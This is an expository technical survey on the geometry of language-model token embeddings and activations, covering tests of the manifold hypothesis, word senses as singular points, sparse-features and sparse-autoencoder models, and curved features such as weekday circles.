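In the sparse-features model, sharp tips can occur only in certain places. If feature strengths can't be negative, the origin is one such place. If strengths also have a maximum, a token whose active features are all at full strength lies at a corner of its piece. At most other points, at least one active feature can get either stronger or weaker, which gives a ridge or a flat region. The two tips in the plot can't both be the origin, so at least one would need another explanation, such as a corner or an artifact of the projection.

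### Limits of the tests and responses to them

Robinson and colleagues state that a failure to reject the manifold hypothesis is uninformative, so the 99.9% of tokens that pass the test have not been shown to lie on a manifold. The growth curve can be perfectly straight even where several sheets cross.

Rejections are also ambiguous, because they depend on Robinson and colleagues' estimate of the reach. If the true reach is smaller than they estimated, the data may come from a smooth manifold that bends sharply. In their discussion, they accordingly conclude that the token embeddings are not manifolds with large reach. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that rejecting regularity implies a singularity, which does not follow if high curvature remains possible.

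The four models are also old and fairly small. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the others from 2023, and none has more than about seven billion parameters. Quemy's rerun, which seems to be the only one published, covers only GPT-2. It rejected the manifold hypothesis for 3 of the 4,000 tokens before he removed the short embeddings and for 2 afterwards. Short vectors may therefore explain most of the high dimensions but not the rejections. Chance could also explain the rejections, since a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce about 4 in 4,000 tests.

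Newer models have dimension estimates but no published runs of the test. Quemy estimated a single dimension for each embedding table from the distances to each token's five nearest neighbours. Removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings lowered the estimate from 63 to 20 in K3, from 71 to 18 in GLM-4.7, and from 754 to 74 in Qwen 3.8-27B. The estimate stayed at 13 in Gemma-4, whose embeddings all have the same length. After the removal, typical estimates for separate regions of a table were within about 10% of the whole-table estimate. This is evidence against large differences in dimension between regions, but each region contained up to 800 tokens, so differences between individual pieces could average out.

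Later work has used the original result in different ways. Carbone (2025), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, illustrates the token space with one-dimensional pieces that cross at a singular point, much like the X in the two-feature example, plus one isolated point. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) drops the assumption of a single global manifold but assumes that a smooth manifold approximates the data in every sufficiently small neighbourhood of related words. This weaker assumption has the same problem, because the test is local and no neighbourhood of a crossing, however small, is a manifold. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) still assumes that token embeddings lie on one smooth, connected manifold.

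### Can context remove singular points?

Robinson and colleagues argue that even if context removes the singular points in the token table at one passage length, they return at the next. If T is the token space, a passage of w tokens is a point in the product $T^w$, which records one embedding for each position. Their argument uses the lemma that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is a manifold too. Setting X to $T^{w-1}$ and Y to T shows that if T is not a manifold, $T^{w-1}$ and $T^w$ cannot both be manifolds. At best, every second passage length could give a manifold.

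The lemma is false in general. In the 1950s R. H. Bing constructed the "dogbone space", which is not a manifold, and proved that its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma's proof already assumes that Y is a manifold, because it treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a submersion, a type of smooth map between manifolds.

The conclusion still holds where several flat sheets meet, as local homology shows. It counts the independent holes in the part of the space that lies on a small shell around a point. On a line, that part is two points with one gap between them. On a plane it is a circle, with one loop, and in higher dimensions it is a sphere with one hole. The count is therefore 1 at every point of a manifold without boundary. At the centre of an X, the shell meets the space at four points with three gaps, so the count is 3. Where three half-planes meet along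 a line, the shell meets them in three arcs that join the same two points. These arcs form two independent loops, so the count is 2.

This count is the total rank of the local homology with rational coefficients. By the Künneth formula, the count at a point of a product is the product of the counts in its factors. If a token lies on a spine with three pages, a passage that repeats that token w times has count $2^w$, so $T^w$ is not a manifold for any w. This is stronger than the original conclusion, which allowed $T^w$ to be a manifold at every second length. In the running example with non-negative strengths, a code with 31 active features lies where 16,353 half-sheets meet, and its count is 16,352. The argument does not apply to the dogbone space, because its count is 1 at every point.

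The argument applies only if the token space has such junctions, and the statistical test can't establish that. It also concerns lists of separate embeddings, not the activations that layers compute from them, and a layer could in principle map the different sheets onto one another.

Robinson and colleagues' second theorem is about the model's output. Let d be the dimension of a manifold that contains the whole token space, ℓ the number of entries in each vector, w the length of the context, and m the number of response tokens. If m is greater than 2wd/ℓ and at most w, a generic transformer reproduces $T^w$ in its output, including any singular points. They use the median dimensions for d. At the smaller radius, 97 response tokens are enough for Mistral-7B and 217 for Pythia-6.9B, but the theorem would require 1,038 for GPT-2, which is more than its context of 1,024. With Quemy's corrected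 median of 41, it would require only 110 for GPT-2.

However, the containing manifold has to include every token, so a median is the wrong quantity to use. In the sparse-features model, a smooth manifold that contains all the pieces must be tangent to every feature direction at the origin. If the features span the whole space, as they do in a dictionary in general position with more features than dimensions, then d equals ℓ. The theorem would then require m to be more than 2w and at most w, which is impossible, so it does not apply to a token space with this structure.

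Robinson and colleagues predict in their abstract that if two prompts mean the same thing but only one contains an irregular token, the model's response to the one with the irregular token will probably be less stable. They leave testing this to future work.

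## Word senses and varying dimension beyond token embeddings

The claim that word vectors violate the manifold hypothesis predates the tests on token embeddings. In *Topology of Word Embeddings*, Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) argued that words with several meanings sit at singular points. They studied static word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context, as token embeddings do for each token. Researchers later looked for varying dimension in text embeddings, in a game-playing network and in the activations of language models. Calculations below without a named source do not come from published work.

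### Words with several meanings as pinch points

Suppose meanings form a manifold in which similar meanings lie close together. The word "mole" can mean a birthmark or a spy, but it has only one vector. If the vectors for words close to each meaning stay close to that vector, two distant regions of the manifold touch at a single point. Jakubowski and colleagues call the result a pinched manifold.

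Removing the word's point reveals such a pinch point, just as removing the crossing did for the X. A small neighbourhood around it then splits into one piece per meaning, whereas on a manifold of two or more dimensions it would stay in one piece.

Jakubowski and colleagues trained word vectors on a corpus of 65 million words and scaled them to length 1. For each word, they took the nearest neighbours (usually 50) and kept only the direction from the word to each one. They grew balls of equal size around these directions and recorded the sizes at which separate clumps merged. Their score, called topological polysemy, adds up these sizes, so widely separated directions give a high score. They compared the score with two counts of each word's meanings and with word frequency.

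| Neighbours | Correlation with human sense clusters (100 words) | Correlation with WordNet meanings (62,049 words) | Correlation with word frequency (127,151 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.085 | −0.006 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.055 | −0.013 |

With a correlation of 0.424, the score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the number of senses among 100 words. Jakubowski and colleagues picked 50 neighbours because that size worked best on those same words. On the larger list from WordNet, a dictionary database, the score accounts for less than 1% of the variation. They point out that WordNet draws very fine distinctions between senses and that their corpus was too small to give good vectors for most of its words. But the WordNet correlation is highest with 10 neighbours, which they consider too few to capture several meanings.

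The score is half the length of the shortest tree that joins all the directions, so it also doesn't count pieces directly. Fifty directions spaced evenly around a circle would score about 3, while 50 mutually perpendicular ones would score 34.6. The published examples run from 26.7 for "reap" to 29.0 for "house". A word can therefore score higher because its neighbours split into more groups or because they vary in more dimensions. The sparse-features model predicts the second effect if each extra meaning adds active features, so the correlation is not specific evidence for pinch points.

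### A two-sense word as a sum of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, give a different account of where such words lie. In their model of text, the topic drifts slowly, and words that match the current topic are more likely to appear. They show that a word's vector is then approximately a fixed linear function of the average of its contexts. If three quarters of the uses of "bat" are about sport and the rest are about animals, the two groups of contexts contribute to the average in those proportions, so the vector for "bat" is approximately three quarters of the vector the sport sense would have as a separate word, plus one quarter of the vector for the animal sense.

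They tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial words with two senses and learning new vectors for them. With ten merged pairs, the cosine similarity between the learned vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.75 to 0.77. These tests held the vectors of all other words fixed, but a version that retrained all the vectors gave 0.86 to 0.92.

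For real words, Arora and colleagues estimated sense vectors from WordNet definitions and example sentences. The cosine between a word's vector and the span of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors in the same 300 dimensions. Even so, more than 40% of the word vector's squared length lies outside the span, which may partly be because each sense vector was estimated from only a paragraph of text.

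They also fitted a sparse-features model to the whole vocabulary, with about 2,000 directions and at most five active per word. The five directions for "tie" correspond to clothing, sports leagues, scorelines, electrical wiring and opera. Opera is a mistake, which they say is common for the fourth or fifth direction.

Suppose the vector for "bat" is a sum of vectors for its senses. Let "noun", "animal" and "sport" be perpendicular feature directions of length 1. The animal sense has strength 0.6 on "noun" and 0.8 on "animal", and the sport sense has strength 0.6 on "noun" and 0.8 on "sport". Each sense lies in the plane spanned by its two features, and the two planes meet along the "noun" line.

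| Share of animal uses | Strengths (noun, animal, sport) | Distance to the animal sense's plane | Distance to the sport sense's plane | Distance to the line where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.6, 0.72, 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The word lies inside a three-dimensional piece that contains both planes. If one sense is rare, the word is close to the plane of the common sense but still far from where the planes cross, because a word there would have neither sense.

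If at most three features can be active at once, "bat" is a regular point of the union. If more can be active, it is usually a singular point, but so is any word with fewer than the maximum number of active features. An extra sense tends to add features, which brings a word closer to the maximum, so the model does not predict that words with several meanings are more likely to be singular points.

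The singular points also have a different shape. Where three half-planes meet along a line, removing one point of the line leaves them joined along the rest, so the neighbourhood stays in one piece. Once vectors are scaled to length 1, the sparse union can have a pinch point only at a word with a single active feature, and "bat" has three. Counting the pieces around each word, even perfectly, would therefore miss most of the crossings that the model predicts.

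### Reconciling the two accounts

The pinch-point and sum accounts differ on what happens to a word's neighbours. At a pinch point, the words close to each meaning must stay close to the shared vector, whereas in the sum, "bat" moves away from both groups. The results for the artificial words of Arora and colleagues support the sum, because the learned vectors landed near the predicted position between the two senses.

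The neighbours can still form separate groups. When both senses are equally common, the two sense vectors lie on exactly opposite sides of "bat", each 0.57 away. If the nearest words cluster around the sense vectors, a sample of 50 neighbours will split into two groups, even though no pieces meet at "bat". With more data, neighbours from every group would get closer to the word at a real pinch point, while the groups around a sum would stay some distance from it. We can't distinguish these cases with a static table, because its vocabulary is finite and we can't sample more points near a given word.

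Jakubowski and colleagues also used clusters of neighbours to sort uses of a word by meaning. By their own ranking, the method came close to the best system in a 2010 competition. But it worked best with 5,000 neighbours per word, so the result is evidence of groups at large distances from the word rather than of a singularity at the word itself.

In activations, word senses could create a crossing in a different place. Suppose a language model has a feature for the word "bat" and adds "animal" or "sport" once the context makes the sense clear. The piece for "bat" with "animal" and the piece for "bat" with "sport" then meet along the "bat" line. An activation lies on this line only if the context has not indicated either sense. If feature strengths can't be negative, two senses give only a fold, but three or more give a singular point.

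The two accounts would therefore agree if the singular points belonged to ambiguous uses of a word rather than to its static vector. Jakubowski and colleagues expected their effect to be weaker in vectors that depend on context, because context partly separates the senses. Under the sparse-features model, the crossings would still exist in those vectors but few activations would fall on them, which neither study tested.

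### Dictionaries fitted to text embeddings

Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for strata of different dimensions by fitting dictionaries directly to the last-layer embeddings of 3,000 texts, 500 from each of six sources such as film reviews, tweets and news. They used seven dictionaries of 32 directions each, with 8 to 32 active at a time. A learned gating network weighted the dictionaries for each text. They then divided the embeddings into five strata and counted the principal directions needed to cover 75% of the variance in each.

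The counts ranged from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa, from 2 to 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, and from 3 to 12 in a small DeepSeek model. Texts from similar sources tended to share a stratum. Li and Sarwate take this as evidence that the space is stratified, but they set the number of strata to five in advance, so the method would have returned five strata for any data.

If more active features give more dimensions, strata that use more active directions should have higher dimension. In the published figures, the correlation between dimension and the number of active directions across the five strata is 0.94 in RoBERTa, 0.52 in Llama and −0.31 in DeepSeek. The RoBERTa correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because every stratum there uses between 19.5 and 20.7 active directions on average, and a gate with no preference among the dictionaries would give 20. In Llama, a stratum of dimension 2 and another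 of dimension 16 both use about 18.5 active directions.

This is a weak test of the sparse-features model. The model has one dictionary with more directions than dimensions, while these experiments used seven small dictionaries that may have no directions in common. Counting the principal directions of a whole stratum also measures the combined spread of all its pieces, which can cover many more dimensions than any single piece.

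### A game-playing transformer

Curry and colleagues applied the volume growth method to a small transformer trained to play a video game in which the player collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. The network turns each image of the game into a vector of 256 numbers, and 250 games gave about 4,500 vectors.

The estimated dimensions fell into four clusters, at 6–8, 9–10, 11–13 and 14–21. Curry and colleagues looked at 20 random images from each cluster. The low-dimensional images mostly came from the start of the game or had few spotlights, while the high-dimensional ones often had many. In one game, the dimension dropped when two spotlights merged. The sparse-features model would explain this pattern if each visible spotlight activates additional features whose strengths depend on its position.

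Other models would also explain this pattern. The possible positions of several spotlights form a space with two dimensions per spotlight, however a network represents them. The pattern therefore shows that the number of dimensions depends on the image's content, but not that the pieces are flat or share directions.

The number of spotlights also did not fully explain the dimension, which rose around the moments when the player collected a coin and, in one game, fell even though a second spotlight had appeared. Curry and colleagues suggest that the number of options open to the player matters more. They compare moments with several options to words with several meanings, and propose that different strategies form strata, with higher dimension where the strata meet. However, volume growth need not be any steeper where strata meet, so a high estimate does not reliably indicate a crossing. The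 comparison also rests on a visual reading of two games, with no statistical test of what drives the dimension.

The estimates also depended on the method. The four clusters come from fits over a fixed range of neighbour counts. Fits over a fixed range of distances gave estimates from 6 to 45, and some images had too few neighbours for any estimate.

In a second game, Curry and Speranzon trained a player to reach a square during a set period, when it appeared filled instead of empty. The vectors formed two clouds, one for each appearance. A singularity detector flagged points near the narrow passage between the clouds and some at the end of the games. A feature with only two possible strengths, zero and one fixed value, would produce two parallel clouds that never meet. A narrow passage would require something more, such as a feature that fades in gradually. The evidence for the passage comes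 mainly from reduced versions of the data, and the detector ran out of memory on a larger version of the game.

### Nearly any growth curve fits a stratified space

Half of the eight volume growth curves that Curry and colleagues plotted flatten and then steepen, which would not happen at small radii in a manifold or fibre bundle. They conclude that a stratified space is a better description. This conclusion excludes little, because they also prove that any rising curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes, ending in a flat line, is the exact volume growth curve at some point in some stratified space.

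Their proof builds a chain of half-discs, one for each segment, each with a dimension that matches its segment's slope. The centre of each half-disc is attached to the top of the one before, so a ball growing from the first centre fills the first half-disc before entering the second, and so on.

However, the construction doesn't give the exact curve. When the ball enters a new half-disc, the part inside it grows from a single point, but the radius is still measured from the first centre. For a line segment of length 1 followed by a half-disc of dimension 2, with distances measured along the space, the slope starts at 1, drops to 0 at the joint, climbs to about 2.6 and then approaches 2.

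A different construction repairs the proof. For a segment of slope n between radii $r_0$ and $r_1$, take a wedge of n-dimensional flat space with its tip at the chosen point, and keep only the part between those two distances. If the volume so far is $V$, choose the width of the wedge so that the total volume at radius $r$ becomes

$$V\left(\frac{r}{r_0}\right)^n.$$

On a log-log plot, this is a straight line of slope n. If one wedge is not wide enough, several can be lined up so that they touch along a common ray. With straight-line distances, the curve then has exactly the required form.

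Every piece in the repaired construction is flat, so requiring flat pieces rules out no more curves of this kind than requiring a stratified space alone. Uneven density weakens the evidence further, since it can bend the growth curve even on a single line. Stratification alone does not predict the distance at which a bend should appear. To make predictions, we need a specific model that relates the curves at different points. For example, in the sparse-features model with perpendicular features, the strength of the weakest active feature predicts this distance, if the neighbouring pieces contain enough data and the noise is small.

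### Local dimension in contextual activations

Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, measured the local dimension of activations themselves. They sampled 60,000 last-layer activations from 7,000 passages and estimated the dimension around each one by applying TwoNN to its 128 nearest neighbours. The estimates varied widely from token to token in every model and dataset they examined. The sparse-features model predicts this if the number of active features varies, but any collection of surfaces with different dimensions would also produce it.

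The estimates also changed with training. After further training on dialogues, the average dimension in RoBERTa fell by 1.19 standard deviations on new dialogues of the same kind, but changed by no more than 0.1 on Reddit comments and Wikipedia. In a BERT model trained to classify emotions, the average dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. Training may have reduced the number of features active on this kind of text, or made the strengths of those features vary together. The estimates alone can't separate these explanations, because both reduce the number of independent directions.

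Ruppik and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their dimension estimates depend on the sample and the neighbourhood size, and they rely only on changes. We therefore shouldn't treat mean dimensions between 7 and 10 as the number of active features. They also leave open how a token's meaning relates to its dimension, so their study doesn't test the claim about words with several meanings.

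### Comparing dimension with active features

A direct test of the sparse-features model would compare the number of active features in each activation with the estimated local dimension around it. Existing studies that combine sparse autoencoders with dimension estimates make related comparisons, but not this one.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each text from its tokens' last-layer activations. Scientific prose averaged about 8, encyclopedic text about 9, and fiction and opinion about 10.5. They then correlated these estimates with individual sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Features for formal academic writing correlated negatively with dimension (about −0.3 to −0.36), while features for personal or emotional writing correlated positively. Pushing activations along these feature directions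 made the model's writing more academic or more emotional. They don't report whether texts with higher dimension have more active features per token.

In the same study, Pedashenko and colleagues found signs that the activations of a text span about 60 dimensions overall, even though their local dimension is only about 10. They take this gap as evidence of strong curvature, but flat pieces can produce it too. If there are 60 perpendicular features and different sets of 10 are active at different points in the text, each piece has 10 dimensions and the pieces together span 60.

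*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features that respond to forms of one word, such as "comment" and "commented", with features that respond to many unrelated things. In the first layer of GPT-2, the estimated dimension was about 60 for the single-word features and 118 for the others. In the final layer, the estimates were 31 and 422. The lower dimension of single-word features fits the sparse-features model if they occur with fewer combinations of other features. But the estimates are up to 50 times those of Ruppik and colleagues. The two studies used different models, layers and estimators, and the 2026 paper used only ten neighbours per point.

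*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the effective number of features rises in the early layers, falls in the middle and then rises again. It compares this pattern with published curves of dimension by layer that also peak early. In one early component, 21,000 features were active at some point, but weighting them by importance gave an effective number of 5,600. Both numbers describe the size of the dictionary in use over a whole dataset. Local dimension depends on how many features are active at once, and that number could stay constant while the dictionary grows.

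Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, looked for strata in the sparse codes. They added noise to activations and measured how this changed the rank (roughly, the number of independent directions in use) of a matrix built from the codes. The rank varied by 57% to 142% depending on the model, and they concluded that the codes are stratified. But sparse codes lie on a union of coordinate subspaces by construction, and noise can switch features on or off in any sparse autoencoder. The result is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the original activations.

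Their comparison of dimensions before and after encoding is more informative. If a dictionary keeps sparse codes distinct and roughly preserves distances, clusters of activations should have similar dimensions to their codes. For months, weekdays and chemical elements in three models, Sun and colleagues found average cluster dimensions of 2.6 to 3.8 in the activations and 2.6 to 4.2 in the codes, and no pair differed by more than 0.6. This agrees with the prediction, but they first reduced both sets of vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which can change distances and therefore the estimated dimensions.

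## Whether curved features contradict the sparse model

The sparse-features model describes activations as combinations of straight lines, but language models represent several concepts along curves, such as the days of the week, which lie around a circle. These curves contradict some parts of the model but not others. Calculations below without a named source do not come from published work.

### Circles that language models use

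Engels and colleagues grouped sparse-autoencoder directions that point in similar ways and plotted what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles, each in a separate group. They call a feature irreducible if no shift or rotation of its coordinates makes it a mixture or makes it separable into independent parts. For the weekdays, the two coordinates share about 0.95 bits of information even at the rotation that makes them most independent. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. They found few others that they could interpret, and they left open how common such features are.

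They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the point's angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

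Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report more shapes in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature outside, and plotted the activation at each sentence's last token. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length each varied along a single line or curve.

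They also steered the model by moving an activation through the average positions for successive values. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and predictably, so position on the curve affects the output. Showing that the curvature itself matters would also require comparing this route with a straight path between two distant values. Bhalla and colleagues say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope, since nobody has established that real activations meet the strict definition.

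### A circle needs two directions

A circle around the origin lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions are enough to represent it. If feature strengths can't be negative, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring directions.

The count is very different if only one direction may be active. On a circle of radius 1, a point at angle θ from a direction drawn from the center is sin θ away from the nearest point along that direction. An error of at most 0.1 requires θ to be at most 5.7 degrees, so each direction covers an arc of 11.5 degrees, and covering the circle takes 32 directions.

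| Active at once | Strengths | Directions for 10% error | Directions for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative | 32 | 315 |
| 1 | Signed | 16 | 158 |
| 2 | Non-negative | 3 (exact) | 3 (exact) |
| 2 | Signed | 2 (exact) | 2 (exact) |

The circle therefore satisfies the containment claim with a small dictionary, provided that two directions can be active together. It violates the filling claim. Between two of the three arrows, the strengths satisfy

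$$a_1^2 + a_2^2 - a_1 a_2 = 1,$$

so they can't vary independently. Two features are active, but the local dimension is 1.

The circle also contradicts the idea that each direction stands for one concept. None of the three arrows represents "weekday" or any particular day, and rotating all three by the same angle gives another dictionary that fits equally well. Engels and colleagues regard their circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

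In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues find that intensity varies along a third direction, which makes the overall shape more like a cone. A cone is a two-dimensional surface that spans three dimensions, so the local dimension is still one too low for the filling claim. Variation in intensity could restore the claim if the radius varied freely within the plane, because the points would then spread over a ring-shaped area of dimension 2, which matches the two active directions.

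### Seven points or a continuous circle

The weekday data mostly form seven clusters with nothing between them. If each cluster were a single point, a sparse model could reproduce all seven exactly with one feature per day, only one of them active at a time. A ring of seven points is therefore compatible even with one direction per concept.

Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" to look for points between the days. In a late layer of Mistral 7B, the early version moved towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday. This rules out seven isolated points, but the intermediate points could still be blends of neighbouring day features. If the strengths of two neighbouring days add up to 1, the blends lie on the sides of a seven-sided polygon, and the middle of each side is only 10% closer to the centre than the circle through the polygon's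 corners. For twelve months, the difference is 3.4%. Measurements must be precise enough to detect these differences to distinguish a curve from such a polygon.

Features with one direction each can also form a ring because of how often they occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small autoencoder whose input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The autoencoder compresses this record into 1,000 numbers by adding up one fixed direction for each word present, so the 1,000 numbers follow the sparse-features equation by construction. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle when projected onto their two main directions of variation. Neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts, so placing their directions close together lets each help to reconstruct the other.

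This effect depends on how much the network has to compress the features. In an artificial version with 12 features, the ring appeared when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs instead. A ring of dictionary directions is therefore weak evidence for a curved feature. Intermediate values and steering results are stronger evidence because they concern the activations themselves.

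### Sums of curved pieces

Bhalla and colleagues generalize the sparse-features model to an additive mixture of manifolds,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $S$ is again a small set of active features, $m_i$ is a point on the manifold of feature $i$, and $f_i$ maps that point into activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, each term is a non-negative multiple of a fixed direction, and the equation becomes $x = Da$. Bhalla and colleagues treat the mixture as a working model and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

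Each curved piece lies in some low-dimensional subspace, so the activations still lie in a union of subspaces, but with a larger k. Representing every point in a subspace of dimension n takes n directions with signed strengths, or n + 1 with non-negative strengths, of which at most n are active at once. But the local dimension no longer matches the number of active directions. Suppose a sentence mentions a weekday, a month and a year, represented by two circles and a helix. These shapes span 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 dimensions, but the sentence's activation can vary in only three independent ways.

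Curved features also change where the pieces meet. Pieces meet where a feature's strength falls to zero, but a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin never reaches zero. If the weekdays lie on such a circle and features occupy perpendicular subspaces, activations with a weekday stay apart from those without one, just as they do when every active feature has a minimum strength.

In the extreme case, every feature is a circle of fixed size and every input has exactly k active features. Each set of k active features then gives a k-dimensional torus (the shape formed by k independent angles), and tori from different sets never meet. Their union is a manifold with many separate parts, although the flat pieces that contain the tori still cross. Curvature can therefore remove singular points that straight features would create. Finding such points would be evidence that features can fade to zero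 rather than having a fixed size, whether or not they are curved.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has only single directions, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways it can represent a curved feature. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the feature's subspace and represents every point of the feature. In tiling, different directions represent different regions. Tiling is called shattering if the sets of active directions barely overlap between regions, and dilution if they overlap heavily but no small group covers the whole shape.

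An ideal sparse decoder provably captures a shape that spans n dimensions if n directions of the dictionary span the same subspace, the reconstruction error is small and the coherence is below 1/(2n − 1). The random dictionary in the running example has a typical coherence of 0.22, slightly above the limit of 0.2 for three dimensions. A trained encoder can also do worse than the ideal decoder.

To see what autoencoders learn in training, they built a synthetic dataset from 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed the manifolds at random orientations in 128 dimensions and added them together a few at a time. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 directions, varying k, the number active at once. For each shape, they checked how well a group of directions could reconstruct it, using no more directions than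 the shape's subspace has dimensions.

The autoencoder captured the shapes best with about four active directions (k = 4). With fewer, unrelated shapes shared directions and the autoencoder broke each shape up. With more, many redundant directions responded to every point. The best value presumably depends on how many shapes are added together and how many dimensions each spans, so this result doesn't show that 4 is right for language models. Shapes may also be easier to capture in this test than in real activations. If each shape takes its usual one to three dimensions, all 48 together span only about 120 dimensions, which fit into the 128 available without superposition.

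Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64, 128 or 256 directions active at once, and kept only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstruction of a curved feature kept improving as they added directions well beyond the number of dimensions it spans, and they classify this as dilution. When the feature was the calendar year, some directions responded to a particular last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to a particular decade.

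These autoencoders reconstruct activations fairly well, so their results do not refute containment. They do undermine two common uses of the dictionary, because counting active directions can overstate the number of active concepts, and a direction interpreted on its own may describe only part of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders with quite different individual directions still agreed closely on the coordinates along a given curve. Some of the disagreement between training runs may therefore come from covering the same shapes with different sets of directions.

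### How the dictionary grows

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of the circle calculation. Suppose that a feature spans n dimensions and that its values include a whole patch of a sphere of radius t. If at most k directions may be active and k is less than n, then reconstructing the feature to within ε takes at least

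$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

directions, where C does not depend on ε. For a circle with one active direction, halving the error doubles this number. For a six-dimensional feature with one active direction, halving the error multiplies it by 32. Once k reaches n, just n directions give zero error.

The steep growth applies to features that vary in many independent ways. A helix is a curve, so it doesn't contain the patch of a sphere that the argument assumes, and the number of single directions needed to cover it grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many dimensions it spans.

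Extra directions can also appear when two would be enough. Many sparse autoencoders are trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute strengths. On a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular directions represent the point halfway between them with strengths of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. A third direction pointing straight at that point represents it with a strength of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any in-between direction lowers the penalized loss when each input gets its best possible code. The proof doesn't cover TopK training, which has no ℓ1 penalty.

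Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study how tiling reduces the number of directions left for other features. In their model, an autoencoder divides N directions among features to minimize the total loss. The i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it n directions leaves a loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. When β is small, a feature keeps taking up directions while its loss falls only slowly.

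If β is larger than α, the number of features that receive at least one direction grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only like

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times larger covers only 5.4 times as many features. A single curved feature is enough to cause the problem. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved and the rest were on-off, an autoencoder with 100 million directions learned only 3 million features.

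Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave like this, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model's true features. Their experiments also give a reason for optimism, because although autoencoders tiled a circle of fixed radius with dozens of directions, extra directions soon stopped helping when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2. This seems to conflict with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that extra directions always help. The reason may be that the proof assumes the best code for every input, while a real encoder switches each direction on at a fixed threshold. A threshold can pick out a narrow range of angles at one radius, but the range widens as the radius increases.

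A growing dictionary could therefore mean either that the activations contain many rare features or that the autoencoder is splitting common ones into smaller parts. This ambiguity makes it harder to choose the limit on dictionary size that a test of containment needs.

### Switching on whole subspaces

Block sparsity avoids tiling by making a small subspace the basic unit. It divides the dictionary's directions into blocks, and all the directions in a block become available together. Eldar and Mishali studied this structured union of subspaces in sampling theory. The activations still lie in a union of subspaces, but far fewer supports are permitted.

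SASA, Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder for GPT-2, has 24,576 directions in 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active for each token. Choosing any 120 directions would allow about $10^{328}$ supports, whereas choosing 20 blocks allows about $10^{54}$. The block version is a stricter hypothesis about which subspaces occur, but it does not restrict movement within a block, so a two-dimensional block can contain a whole circle.

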